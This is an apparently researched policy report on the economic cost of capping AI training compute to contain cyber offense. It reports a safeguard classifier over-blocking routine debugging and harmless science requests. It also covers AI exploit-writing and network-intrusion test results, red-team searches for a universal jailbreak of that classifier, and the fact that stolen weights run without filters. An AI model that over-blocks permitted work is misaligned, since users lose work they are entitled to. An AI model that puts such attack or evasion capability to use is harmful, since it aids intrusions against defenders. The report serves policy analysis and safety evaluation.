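# The economic cost of limiting AI coding ability to contain cyber offense

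## What a training cap would limit and how its cost is counted

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. More computation generally produces a more capable model, so governments could use a cap to limit capability. One purpose would be to contain cyberattacks. AI models can now find and exploit software flaws, and a cap, if it worked, would stop that skill from growing.

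A training cap cannot limit hacking skill alone. A model has to read and understand a program to find a flaw in it, and businesses pay for the same ability when they want software written or repaired. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that developers have commercial reasons to train models to write code, and that the skill carries over to attack. A government that capped training to weaken hackers would therefore also hold back a product that firms buy.

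The best-known draft of a training cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). Its main aim is to prevent an AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, which Scher and colleagues think could wipe out humanity. They list large-scale cyberattacks among the lesser dangers that a halt would reduce. Their draft is still the most useful one for working out costs because it includes numbers.

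### The basic terms

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and code through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would be the car's speed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or a 4 followed by 24 zeros.

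Scher and colleagues would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The rule would ban a new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which used four times the limit.

Developers usually train a model in a long general phase, called pre-training, and then train it further on narrower tasks such as writing code that passes tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for how much of this training to count, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts later work meant to improve the model before release. The choice matters for a cap aimed at hacking, because if the law counted only pre-training, a developer could keep training a capped model on programming for as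 long as its budget lasted.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, is one now.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs, tests and repairs software over many steps with little human help. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a standard test that is fairly representative of this work. The model receives the code of a real project and a real bug report, and must produce a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. A coding agent in a business works in much the same way. It opens files, finds the faulty line, rewrites it, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail.

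A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner did not intend. Google used AI to find one in SQLite, a database program, after human reviewers had missed it, and repaired it before the public release. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability. If a login page never checks how long a typed name is, that omission is the vulnerability, and a script that gets in by typing an overlong name with a command hidden at the end is the exploit. Skilled people used to take about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit, according to a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart that Murphy and Stone cite.

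### Freeze, rollback and slowdown

People who argue about "stopping AI" often have different policies in mind, and the costs of those policies are far apart.

A freeze forbids training models stronger than today's but leaves today's models in service. A 2023 open letter called for a temporary freeze, asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and customers could keep using the current ones exactly as before. This is possible because training a model is separate from running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A law can therefore restrict the large clusters without restricting the use of existing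 models.

A FLOP ceiling only approximates a freeze, and it can be too strict or too loose. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train many models now on sale, so a developer could keep selling such a model but could not train a replacement with as much compute. Better methods and data also let developers get more ability from the same compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects progress to continue under a fixed limit for this reason, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research.

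A rollback withdraws models that people already use. Barnett describes an extreme case in which states distrust each other's monitoring, so they switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm the shutdown. That would eliminate the economic benefit of running existing models, and Barnett treats it as a last resort. A milder rollback might ban a single model.

A government that believes existing models are already too dangerous might consider a rollback despite the expense, because a freeze would leave those models' hacking skill in place. But a rollback would take coding agents away from law-abiding customers at once, while criminals with copies of the model weights might keep them. The weights of the leading freely downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

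A slowdown lets training runs grow, but less quickly than they otherwise would, so businesses still get better coding agents, but later. Under what 80,000 Hours calls a speed limit, no company may use more than a set amount of compute on one model, and that amount rises gradually. Finke also envisages a series of increases, each tied to a condition the parties have agreed on. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a looser approach that would give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

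A slowdown and a freeze require nearly the same enforcement. Barnett notes that both require a state to be able to see who is training what. The choice between them mostly changes how much capability the economy goes without, and for how long.

Some narrower measures do not limit training compute. The US Commerce Department used an export law to delay the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking ability, according to a statement by the congressman Ted Lieu in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Chinese developers have reduced models' offensive abilities before release. Companies can also filter requests to a model with a safeguard classifier, which detects risky requests and blocks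 them or passes them to a weaker model.

### Foregone value

The forgone value of a cap is what the economy would gain without the cap minus what it would gain with it. Both are future gains. Sales of today's coding agents would continue under a freeze, so current revenue from them doesn't measure what the freeze would cost.

An invented example shows how far off the shortcut can be. Imagine a country whose firms pay $10 billion a year for coding agents. The agents bring the country a gain of $30 billion a year after the cost of supplying them. The government is considering a slowdown, a freeze and a rollback, and its economists project the yearly gain under each, in billions of dollars:

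| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Foregone value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 40 | 55 | 75 | 170 | none |
| Slowdown | 38 | 48 | 62 | 148 | 22 |
| Freeze | 36 | 40 | 42 | 118 | 52 |
| Rollback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 170 |

The cost calculation does not use the $10 billion of current sales. The freeze costs $4 billion in its first year, less than half of current sales, and $33 billion in its third, more than three times current sales. Current sales can therefore overstate or understate the cost, depending on how long the freeze lasts.

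The gain keeps rising under the freeze because more firms adopt existing agents and learn to use them well, a process economists call diffusion. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to slow diffusion as little as possible and ideally to speed it up. They also want companies to move resources away from the riskiest research, partly towards spreading the benefits of existing AI. Some of the engineers and chips would do other work once the big training runs stop, and an accurate freeze row has to include that work.

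The no-cap row is the least trustworthy, because nobody would observe it if a cap were in place. If models were about to stop improving anyway, a freeze would cost almost nothing. If they were about to improve very fast, three years of lost gains could be far larger than the figures above. An economist can subtract cyber damage from the no-cap row or count its prevention as a benefit of the cap, but doing both would count the same damage twice.

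Enforcing the cap is a cost separate from the value foregone. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Someone has to pay for the facilities and inspectors even if the cap prevents no useful programs.

### Four measures, and which of them add up

"The gain" in the table depends on how the value of AI coding is measured. Estimates cover at least four kinds of value: sellers' revenue, users' savings, national output and faster research. These overlap, so adding them all together counts some of the value more than once and produces a meaningless total.

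Sellers' revenue, the money AI companies take in, is the easiest figure to find, though companies often announce it as run-rate revenue, meaning the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. It is a poor measure of loss because part of it pays for chips, electricity and staff that could do other work, and because it can fall without any loss to the country as a whole. Under a freeze, for example, rival companies might reach the same ceiling as the leader and undercut its prices. The leader's revenue would then shrink while customers had the same tools for less.

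Users' savings are what a tool is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. Economists call this consumer surplus, even when the buyer is a firm. Take a bank that pays $1,000 for a coding agent and saves programmers' time worth $4,000. The bank is $3,000 better off. If supplying the agent cost the seller $600, the seller has made a profit of $400, and together they have gained

($4,000 − $1,000) + ($1,000 − $600) = $3,400.

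The price doesn't affect the total, because the $1,000 only moved from the bank to the seller. Adding the seller's revenue to the full value of the time saved would give $5,000, which counts the bank's payment twice.

National output, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, less what firms use up in producing it. Statisticians subtract the bank's subscription as one of those inputs, so the benefit appears only in what the economy produces with the time saved. If the programmers move to other work worth $4,000, and the seller's $600 of resources would otherwise have made something worth $600, output rises by $3,400. This is the same gain as before, so adding the two figures would count it twice. The two measures differ if the programmers find no other work. The bank still saves $4,000, but that saving is the programmers' lost pay, and the country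 produces no more than it did.

Output also barely captures the benefit to a hobbyist who builds an app with a free coding agent, since the hobbyist may value it highly but pay nothing. Analysts can add an estimate of such household gains to output. The cost of a cap also differs by country. A country that buys coding agents from abroad would lose its users' savings, but the lost profits would fall on the seller's country.

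Faster research is the hardest of the four to account for. Suppose a coding agent writes the data analysis for a medical laboratory, so a new drug arrives a year earlier. The laboratory's spending counts toward output now, but the drug's benefits come much later and include better health, which output does not measure. These benefits can be added to an estimate of programmers' time saved, which leaves them out, but adding them to a long-run forecast of output could count them twice, since the forecast may already include faster research. Research on AI itself carries the same risk, because its main product is better models, and the no-cap row of the table already includes what those models would bring.

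An estimate of the cap's cost should start from one of two bases and add only what that base omits. The first is users' savings after payment plus sellers' profits, and the second is the change in national output. Free household use can be added to national output, and later research results can be added to either base if the estimate has left them out. Revenue should not be added to either.

The same rule applies to share prices. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on financial markets, and shares in AI companies would probably fall. But a share price is largely investors' estimate of future profits, so if the total already includes the lost profits, adding the fall in share prices would count the same loss twice.

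## Why coding skill and vulnerability discovery are hard to separate

A training cap is meant to limit hacking, but most of its economic cost comes from limiting programming. If developers could remove a model's hacking skill without reducing its programming skill, a government could require that instead and avoid this cost. The case for a cap therefore depends on coupling, the degree to which the two skills rise and fall together.

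If coding and hacking skill are closely linked, a cap on AI coding ability is expensive because limiting hacking skill also limits programming skill. The same link makes the cap effective, since a developer held to one level of general ability would struggle to build a model that is much better at hacking. If the link is loose, a cap is a poor tool because governments could find less expensive ones and developers could stay under the limit while training models specifically for attack. Such training is already a concern because a specialised security model can need little compute.

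### What debugging and attack have in common

Suppose a photo program crashes whenever a customer opens a particular picture. The programmer who gets the complaint reads the code that loads pictures and sees that it sets aside memory according to the width written in the file. She guesses that this file gives a false width, makes a test picture with the same fault, and confirms that it crashes the program. Then she adds a check on the width. Someone hunting for vulnerabilities does nearly all of this too. Without a complaint to start from, he must look for places where the program uses input without checking it, but he reads the same code and tests his guesses in the same way.

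Real products contain far more code than one person can keep in mind. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5 model made a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day for the payments company Stripe, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account, not a controlled test, but it shows what firms want from a coding agent. A model that can follow one change through that much code is also better able to notice where distant parts of a program rely on conflicting assumptions, and many vulnerabilities are conflicts of this kind.

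Programmers and attackers also need to predict what a program will do. In a coding test called ProgramBench, a model receives a program in machine instructions, along with its manual, and must write new source code that behaves identically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of the models, lists ProgramBench among its measures of coding ability. But it gives no score for Fable 5, because that model's safety filter treats the task as hacking and blocks it.

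Coding and cyber offense also both require stamina. FrontierSWE, another coding test, allows an agent 20 hours for each engineering problem. An agent that loses track of its plan after an hour would be no use for these problems or for a long intrusion.

Some abilities are useful mainly for attack. A crash usually just stops a program, but an attacker wants to control it, and modern browsers and operating systems have protections meant to keep a crash from being turned into control. ExploitBench, a test by Lee and Brumley that Anthropic uses, measures progress from crash to control in 16 steps, using real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Few programmers ever have to get past such protections or move unnoticed through a company's network.

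Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's models in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review attributes Claude Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A maintainer with hundreds of automated bug reports to sort would value that proof, so a model that could not write exploits would be somewhat worse at defence.

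### The evidence that the skills rise together

Most of the evidence comes from one family of models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. In June it released a successor as Mythos 5 for vetted users and as Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, for everyone else. Anthropic also has a cheaper line called Opus. Opus 4.8 was on sale when Fable 5 appeared, and Opus 5 followed in July.

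Anthropic said in April that it had not trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks and that the model's cyber skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes large gains across software engineering, reasoning and research assistance, and gives the cyber skills as the main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic also wrote that the cyber skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

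Anthropic knows what it trained on, and outsiders cannot check, but its explanation is still an inference. To confirm it, the company would have to train two models that are identical except that one gets much less programming practice, then compare how well they hack.

The most detailed outside test came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI gave the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten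 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI measured only hacking, so its scores alone cannot show that coding and hacking ability rise together. But AISI described the gain on the capture-the-flag exercises as continued improvement and the gain on the long simulation as significant. The exercises test skills one at a time, while the simulation rewards a model for completing a long task. Firms pay for that same ability when they leave a coding agent to work all day.

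Nobody was defending AISI's test network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The model also kept making progress up to the largest budget AISI allowed, 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A training cap does not limit how much people spend on running a model, so an attacker with a capped model could still get further by paying for more tokens.

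Epoch AI reviewed finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and found that the two have improved differently. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

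The best models had already nearly mastered every public test of vulnerability discovery that Epoch found, so it looked at records of real flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations ran 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, as defenders used Mythos Preview. Epoch did not attribute the whole rise to a better model, because Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software whose maintainers had reportedly already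 used several AI scanners.

If Epoch is right that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, a freeze would come too late to remove that skill. It could stop further improvement, and most of the recent improvement has been in exploiting vulnerabilities. The programming loss would be the same whether the freeze limited discovery or exploitation, so a government should not count preventing AI vulnerability discovery as a benefit of the freeze.

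Anthropic's system cards report scores for both skills, which allows a rough check on how closely the two move together. SWE-bench Pro consists of repair tasks from active software projects. The ExploitBench column shows how many of 16 steps each model completed on average.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro (%) | ExploitBench (steps of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80.3 | 10.80 |
| Opus 5 | 79.2 | 10.14 |
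| Mythos Preview | 77.8 | 9.90 |
| Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 5.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 4.44 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and the correlation is 0.96, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. That number is weak evidence because there are only five models, four of them from one company, and stronger models tend to be better at most things, which would produce a high correlation between almost any two demanding tests. But for a cap, it matters little whether coding practice causes hacking skill or both come from some broader ability, because the cap would limit both if that ability depends on training compute.

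GPT-5.5 also breaks the pattern on another test. It trailed Mythos Preview by 19 points on SWE-bench Pro, yet the two models scored about the same on AISI's expert exercises (71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error), according to The Decoder. Epoch attributes some of the apparent parity to tests on which scores were already near the maximum and to the use of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Still, a regulator who knew only a model's coding score could badly misjudge its hacking skill.

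The averages in the table also don't show how sharply the rate of complete control rose. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 each made 410 attempts at ExploitBench. Opus 4.8 reached complete control in 2 of them, Opus 5 in 99 and Mythos 5 in 132. Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the coding score rose by 11 points, while the share of attempts that reached complete control rose from under 1% to about a third.

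If a cap had stopped Anthropic at the level of Opus 4.8, attackers would have gone without nearly all the complete exploits, and customers would have given up 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro. But a percentage point on a coding test has no fixed economic value. On the hardest portion of FrontierCode, which tests whether a change is good enough for a project to accept, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Fable 5 scored 29.3%. The jobs that only the newer model can do may be worth much more than an 11-point gain suggests, because firms still need experienced engineers for them.

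### Leaving hacking out of the training

Claude Opus 5 comes closest to testing whether a developer can build a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking. Anthropic states in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. This is a milder measure than removing all security-related text from the training data, which Anthropic does not claim to have done.

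The results below come from the two system cards, and the cyber tests ran with safeguards off. In Anthropic's version of OSS-Fuzz, a model must find an unknown flaw in open-source software and then build on it. In the Firefox test, the model receives known crashes and must produce a working exploit. CyScenarioBench, by the company Irregular, simulates whole attacks with monitoring and fictional employees.

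| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, coding | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| ProgramBench, first round, coding | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any flaw found | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The table uses the June card's score of 61.5% for Opus 4.8 at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz. The July card gives 38.5%, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the July figure may well be the share of targets on which the model found nothing.

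Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at programming and finding flaws, but worse at turning flaws into exploits. It produced 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. If leaving out cyber tasks caused the gap, it reduced working Firefox exploits by 41% and lowered the SWE-bench Pro score by about one point. Any training cap would probably sacrifice more coding ability for the same reduction in exploits.

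The omission may not explain the gap. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had no security training either, yet the company thought it too dangerous to release. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may also differ in size. Anthropic doesn't disclose the sizes of its models, but it charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller. A smaller model might do worse on the hardest tasks regardless of its training.

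The comparison with Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence that the two are hard to separate. Working Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with a model that Anthropic had trained without hacking practice. Anthropic thinks the skill probably came from general improvement. The exploits worked against one component of the browser without its outer layers of protection, so they would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. But Opus 4.8 mostly failed against the same simplified target.

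AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. On Doing Life, a harder network with basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. So even if Opus 5 was weaker at writing exploits, it could still carry an attack through a small, weakly defended network once it was inside.

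Coding and cyber skill also rose together in later models. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page, reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards completed 67.6% of the CyScenarioBench attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a model Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Opus 5.5 also scored 45.5% on a newer version of the FrontierCode programming test, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, the public form of Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 then passed Opus 5.5 on the cyber test, and its public form passed Opus 5.5 on the coding test. The page doesn't state whether Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, so it can't establish whether leaving them out still had any effect. Its figures do show that a model from the cheaper line overtook an earlier restricted model in both skills.

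Opus 5 matters to the economic cost of a cap mainly because it suggests an alternative. A government could ask developers to leave attack practice out of training, which appears to affect programmers little. The benefit of a cap would then be only the additional hacking it prevents. Judging by Opus 5, leaving out attack practice would still leave models with nearly all of their flaw-finding ability and a large share of their exploit-writing ability. A cap aimed at those remaining abilities would also limit everything else the models do.

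### Filtering requests instead

Fable 5 keeps its full ability in both skills, and a safeguard classifier separates them during use by filtering requests. A small detector first checks the model's internal activity on every request. If it flags something, a separate AI model reviews the exchange and determines whether to block it. On most services, a flagged request then goes to Opus 4.8, so the customer gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

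When Anthropic ran the filter on the 410 ExploitBench attempts, it flagged 407. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filter on any request, and found none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of those involved biology or chemistry rather than hacking. Averaged across all kinds of sessions, the effect on customers appears small, but programmers who work at the command line were affected much more.

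Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 such tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but the filter sent 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8, which lowered its score by roughly 3.7 points. That is about 70% of Mythos 5's 5.3-point improvement over Opus 4.8, though the true share could be quite different because the estimate rests on a few points across 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the filter barely lowered Fable 5's score, which was 80% compared with 80.3% for Mythos 5.

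Science and engineering work can also trigger the filter. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks in fields such as computational biology and physics simulation, Fable 5's filter flagged 42% of the agent's requests, affecting 26% of its attempts. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists frequent fallbacks and refusals of harmless science questions among users' complaints about Fable 5.

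The restrictions then became more disruptive for programmers, at least for a time. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in June to comply with a US government order, and it restored the model on 1 July with new classifiers. MeriTalk reported that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8 while Anthropic refined the classifiers over the following weeks, but it did not say how much work this affected. The classifiers needed to let debugging through, but Anthropic still had trouble distinguishing it from attacks, even with access to the model's internal activity.

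A cap that had stopped Anthropic at Opus 4.8 would have removed the whole improvement on both tests, 5.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 11.1 on SWE-bench Pro. The filter lowers scores less on both, by a wide margin for ordinary repairs and a narrower one for command-line work. The advantage of a cap is that the stronger skill never exists. A filter works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, and thieves who copied the weights could run the model without it.

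With Opus 5, Anthropic began letting every customer use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write software, because it considers finding bugs a core part of making software secure. It still blocks writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that most software customers receive. On FrontierBench, the Opus 5 filter flagged 5% of requests, down from 42% for Fable 5.

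With the new rule, Anthropic in effect admits that debugging and finding flaws in source code are too similar to separate without making the model less useful than customers will accept. The rule rests on the assumption that people who have the source code are mostly defenders. That is reasonable for a bank's private software but less so for open-source programs, which anyone can read and many companies depend on. Even so, Anthropic can keep selling debugging help while refusing to write exploits, and it can lift some restrictions for verified security teams. A ceiling on training compute allows no such exceptions, because it would leave defenders and attackers with the same weaker model.

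## How much a cap would slow coding ability

Developers would keep finding better methods under a cap, so the cap's cost depends on how much of the progress in coding comes from bigger training runs rather than better methods.

### From a ceiling to a delay

Researchers define effective compute as the number of operations in a training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability each operation produces. If a new method achieves the same ability with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and a run of the same size has three times as much effective compute as before.

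Suppose training compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of a. Without a cap, effective compute grows by c × a each year. Once developers reach a fixed ceiling, training compute stops growing and only the growth in efficiency remains, so after t years effective compute has grown by a^t. To match one year of uncapped progress, developers need

a^t = c × a, so t = ln(ca) / ln(a) years,

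where ln is the natural logarithm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts c at about 5 for the most compute-intensive models and cites research that puts a between 2 and 6. Scher and colleagues use a = 3. With c = 5 and a = 3, a year of progress takes ln 15 / ln 3 = 2.71 / 1.10, or about 2.5 years. With a = 6 instead, it takes ln 30 / ln 6 = 3.40 / 1.79, or about 1.9 years.

The lag grows for as long as the cap lasts. After three years with a = 3, developers would have the models they could otherwise have built in 1.2 years, which puts them 1.8 years behind. Barnett cites estimates of a of up to 60. The table keeps c at 5 and includes a = 16 as an intermediate value.

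| Yearly growth in efficiency (a) | Years needed for one uncapped year's progress | Years behind after a three-year cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Estimates of efficiency range from 3 to 60, but this twentyfold difference changes the lag by only about a factor of two because the formula uses logarithms. Even with the highest estimate, the lag is noticeable.

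In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) relate effective compute to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. It shows what programmers would go without more concretely than a delay in years does. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon rises in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of about 0.45.

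With c = 5 and a = 3, that means the time horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year without a cap and 1.6-fold with one. If agents can handle one-hour tasks today, after three years they would handle 40-hour tasks without a cap but only 4.5-hour tasks with one. These task lengths are rough because the exponent comes from just two families of freely available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the relationship seems to flatten somewhat for the largest of them.

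### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Small errors in the other estimates can therefore change the result a lot. Whitfill and colleagues start with the growth in time horizons, work out how much effective compute it would have required, and subtract the growth in actual compute. They estimate that a is about 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. In the delay formula, the low end of that interval gives a delay of 3.4 years and the high end gives 1.4 years.

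Estimates also depend on what researchers count as progress. Scher and colleagues base their figure of 3 on a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which leaves out post-training, the narrower training that follows pre-training. That is a serious omission for coding, since models get much of their practice at writing and repairing programs during post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

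The same scale allows a rough check on the delay formula. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, while models trained with a fixed amount of compute gained about 0.3. At the slower rate, a year of frontier progress would take about 1.8 years, close to the 1.9 that the formula gives for a = 6. The check isn't independent, because both numbers come from the same data.

The gain also depends on the size of the training run, because some methods save little compute on a small run and a great deal on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years (about 2.7-fold a year) with the gain at a tiny scale of 10^16 FLOP, which might be only 20-fold over the same period (about 1.35-fold a year). Most of the measured gain at 2023 scales came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's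 language models.

Part of the apparently steady progress in methods may therefore have come from developers moving to larger runs, where those methods help more. A cap would stop that part of the progress. But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft, so the 1.35 figure is not a forecast for a capped industry.

Progress shared across the industry also differs from the advantage one company gets from its private techniques. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. In those proportions, a year of progress would take more than five years under a cap if nothing else improved. But the same paper finds that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability,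 so a developer at the cap with poor methods could still gain a lot by copying a more efficient developer. A 61-fold gain is worth about a year and a half of uncapped progress at c = 5 and a = 3, though a developer can make it only once.

Very high estimates of efficiency gains are the least reliable guide to the best capped models, because efficiency improves most visibly below the frontier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used scores for more than 5,000 freely available models and found that the model size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Model size is not the same as training compute, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on the tests. Developers also often train small models on the output of larger ones. Under a cap, they could keep using the output of today's best models, but they could not build much larger models to use next.

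For models at the ceiling, an *a* between 3 and 6 is easier to defend than 16 or 60, and that range implies a delay of roughly two to two and a half years for each year of progress. All of these figures are for a world without a cap, and a cap might change *a*.

### Whether efficiency would keep growing

Researchers need compute to find better methods, because they test changes on a small model and then on a bigger one. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, growth in efficiency follows growth in the compute available for such experiments. If compute for both experiments and training grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. When they allow for the growing number of researchers, the time horizon's growth slows by about 45% instead of 50%.

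By their figures, the slowdown also depends on what a government caps. If it limits only the size of each training run, and companies keep expanding their experiments fivefold a year, efficiency grows about 2.2-fold a year and one year's progress takes three years. If total compute for experiments also stops growing, only the increase in research staff keeps efficiency rising. Efficiency growth then settles at about 1.35-fold a year, and one year's progress takes about eight years.

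A ceiling on single runs resembles the three-year case more closely, because a company can run thousands of small experiments without exceeding it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

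That is good evidence that small experiments produce useful ideas, but it doesn't measure how much each idea contributed. If a few changes account for most of the gain, the missing half could include the most important ones. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the amount required has also doubled each year, so a fixed cap would rule out more of them over time.

AI systems could instead shorten the delay by raising *a* during the cap. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute for experiments. Barnett points out that a model able to do AI research could drive rapid gains in efficiency just by running, without a new large training run. This could happen under a cap if the models already in service when it begins are good enough at AI research.

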